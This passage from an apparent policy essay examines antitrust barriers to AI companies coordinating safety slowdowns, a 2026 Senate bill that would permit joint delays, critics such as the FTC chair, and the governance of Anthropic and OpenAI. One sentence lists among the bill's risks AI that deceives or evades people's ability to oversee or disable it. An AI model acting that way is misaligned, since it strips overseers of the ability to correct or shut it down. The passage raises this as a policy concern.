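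Uncertainty about antitrust law discourages even modest cooperation. The two US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and companies that ask for official advice may wait months. Companies that cooperate also risk being sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a September complaint that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

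That month Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown and an antitrust exemption to make it possible. U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It would let companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit training or release. These risks include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or disable it, for example through deceptive or evasive activity. That covers misalignment, so the bill would make concern about misalignment a reason to relax competition law.

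The bill has several safeguards. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division first but wouldn't need approval. The department could ask a court to stop the delay if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. But the notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn why a product was late.

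An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave antitrust officials more power. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general, and either could have challenged unreasonably anticompetitive conduct, even if the companies acted in good faith. The Senate bill drops the FTC's role and the separate test for unreasonably anticompetitive conduct. It specifies that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets, but it has no such clause for agreements to delay. A company would therefore have to rely on the bill's "exclusive purpose" requirement to show that a delay wasn't a cover for either practice.

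Google endorsed the bill in a statement released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The Just Security article's writers also support the bill, and their institute advised its sponsors. Gold (2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also opposed an exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson's warning is fair when companies choose both the length of a pause and the rules for new competitors. It is less convincing against a pause that erodes the leaders' advantage, since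 a company just behind them could use the time to catch up.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust specialists, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. The lawyer Evan Miller sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

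One of the Chamber's experts argued that developers' own incentives had proved inadequate and that the government should regulate developers in advance. A law requiring every developer to pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law, not making a deal with one another. An antitrust exemption would let each company decide whether to pause.

### Who controls the company?

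Another way to restrain a developer is to change who can overrule its managers. Fortune reported that Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share. This arrangement makes it harder for investors to push the company to move faster, but also harder for them to push the founders to be more cautious.

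The trust can replace directors who ignore safety, so it is a check on management. But it is closer to self-governance than to an external constraint, because its powers come from Anthropic's own corporate documents, which the company can amend, and the public does not vote on the trustees.

OpenAI's structure gives outsiders more involvement. When it reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about a quarter of the business and the right to appoint its board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. On safety and security, directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

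State officials can take OpenAI to court if it breaks these commitments, so the commitments are a real external constraint. But they don't let an attorney general decide whether a model is safe. The foundation's committee decides that, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the reorganization took effect.

Neither structure can restrain a competitor. If Anthropic's trustees made the company stop training, OpenAI could keep training, and if the two companies agreed to stop, they could face an antitrust suit.
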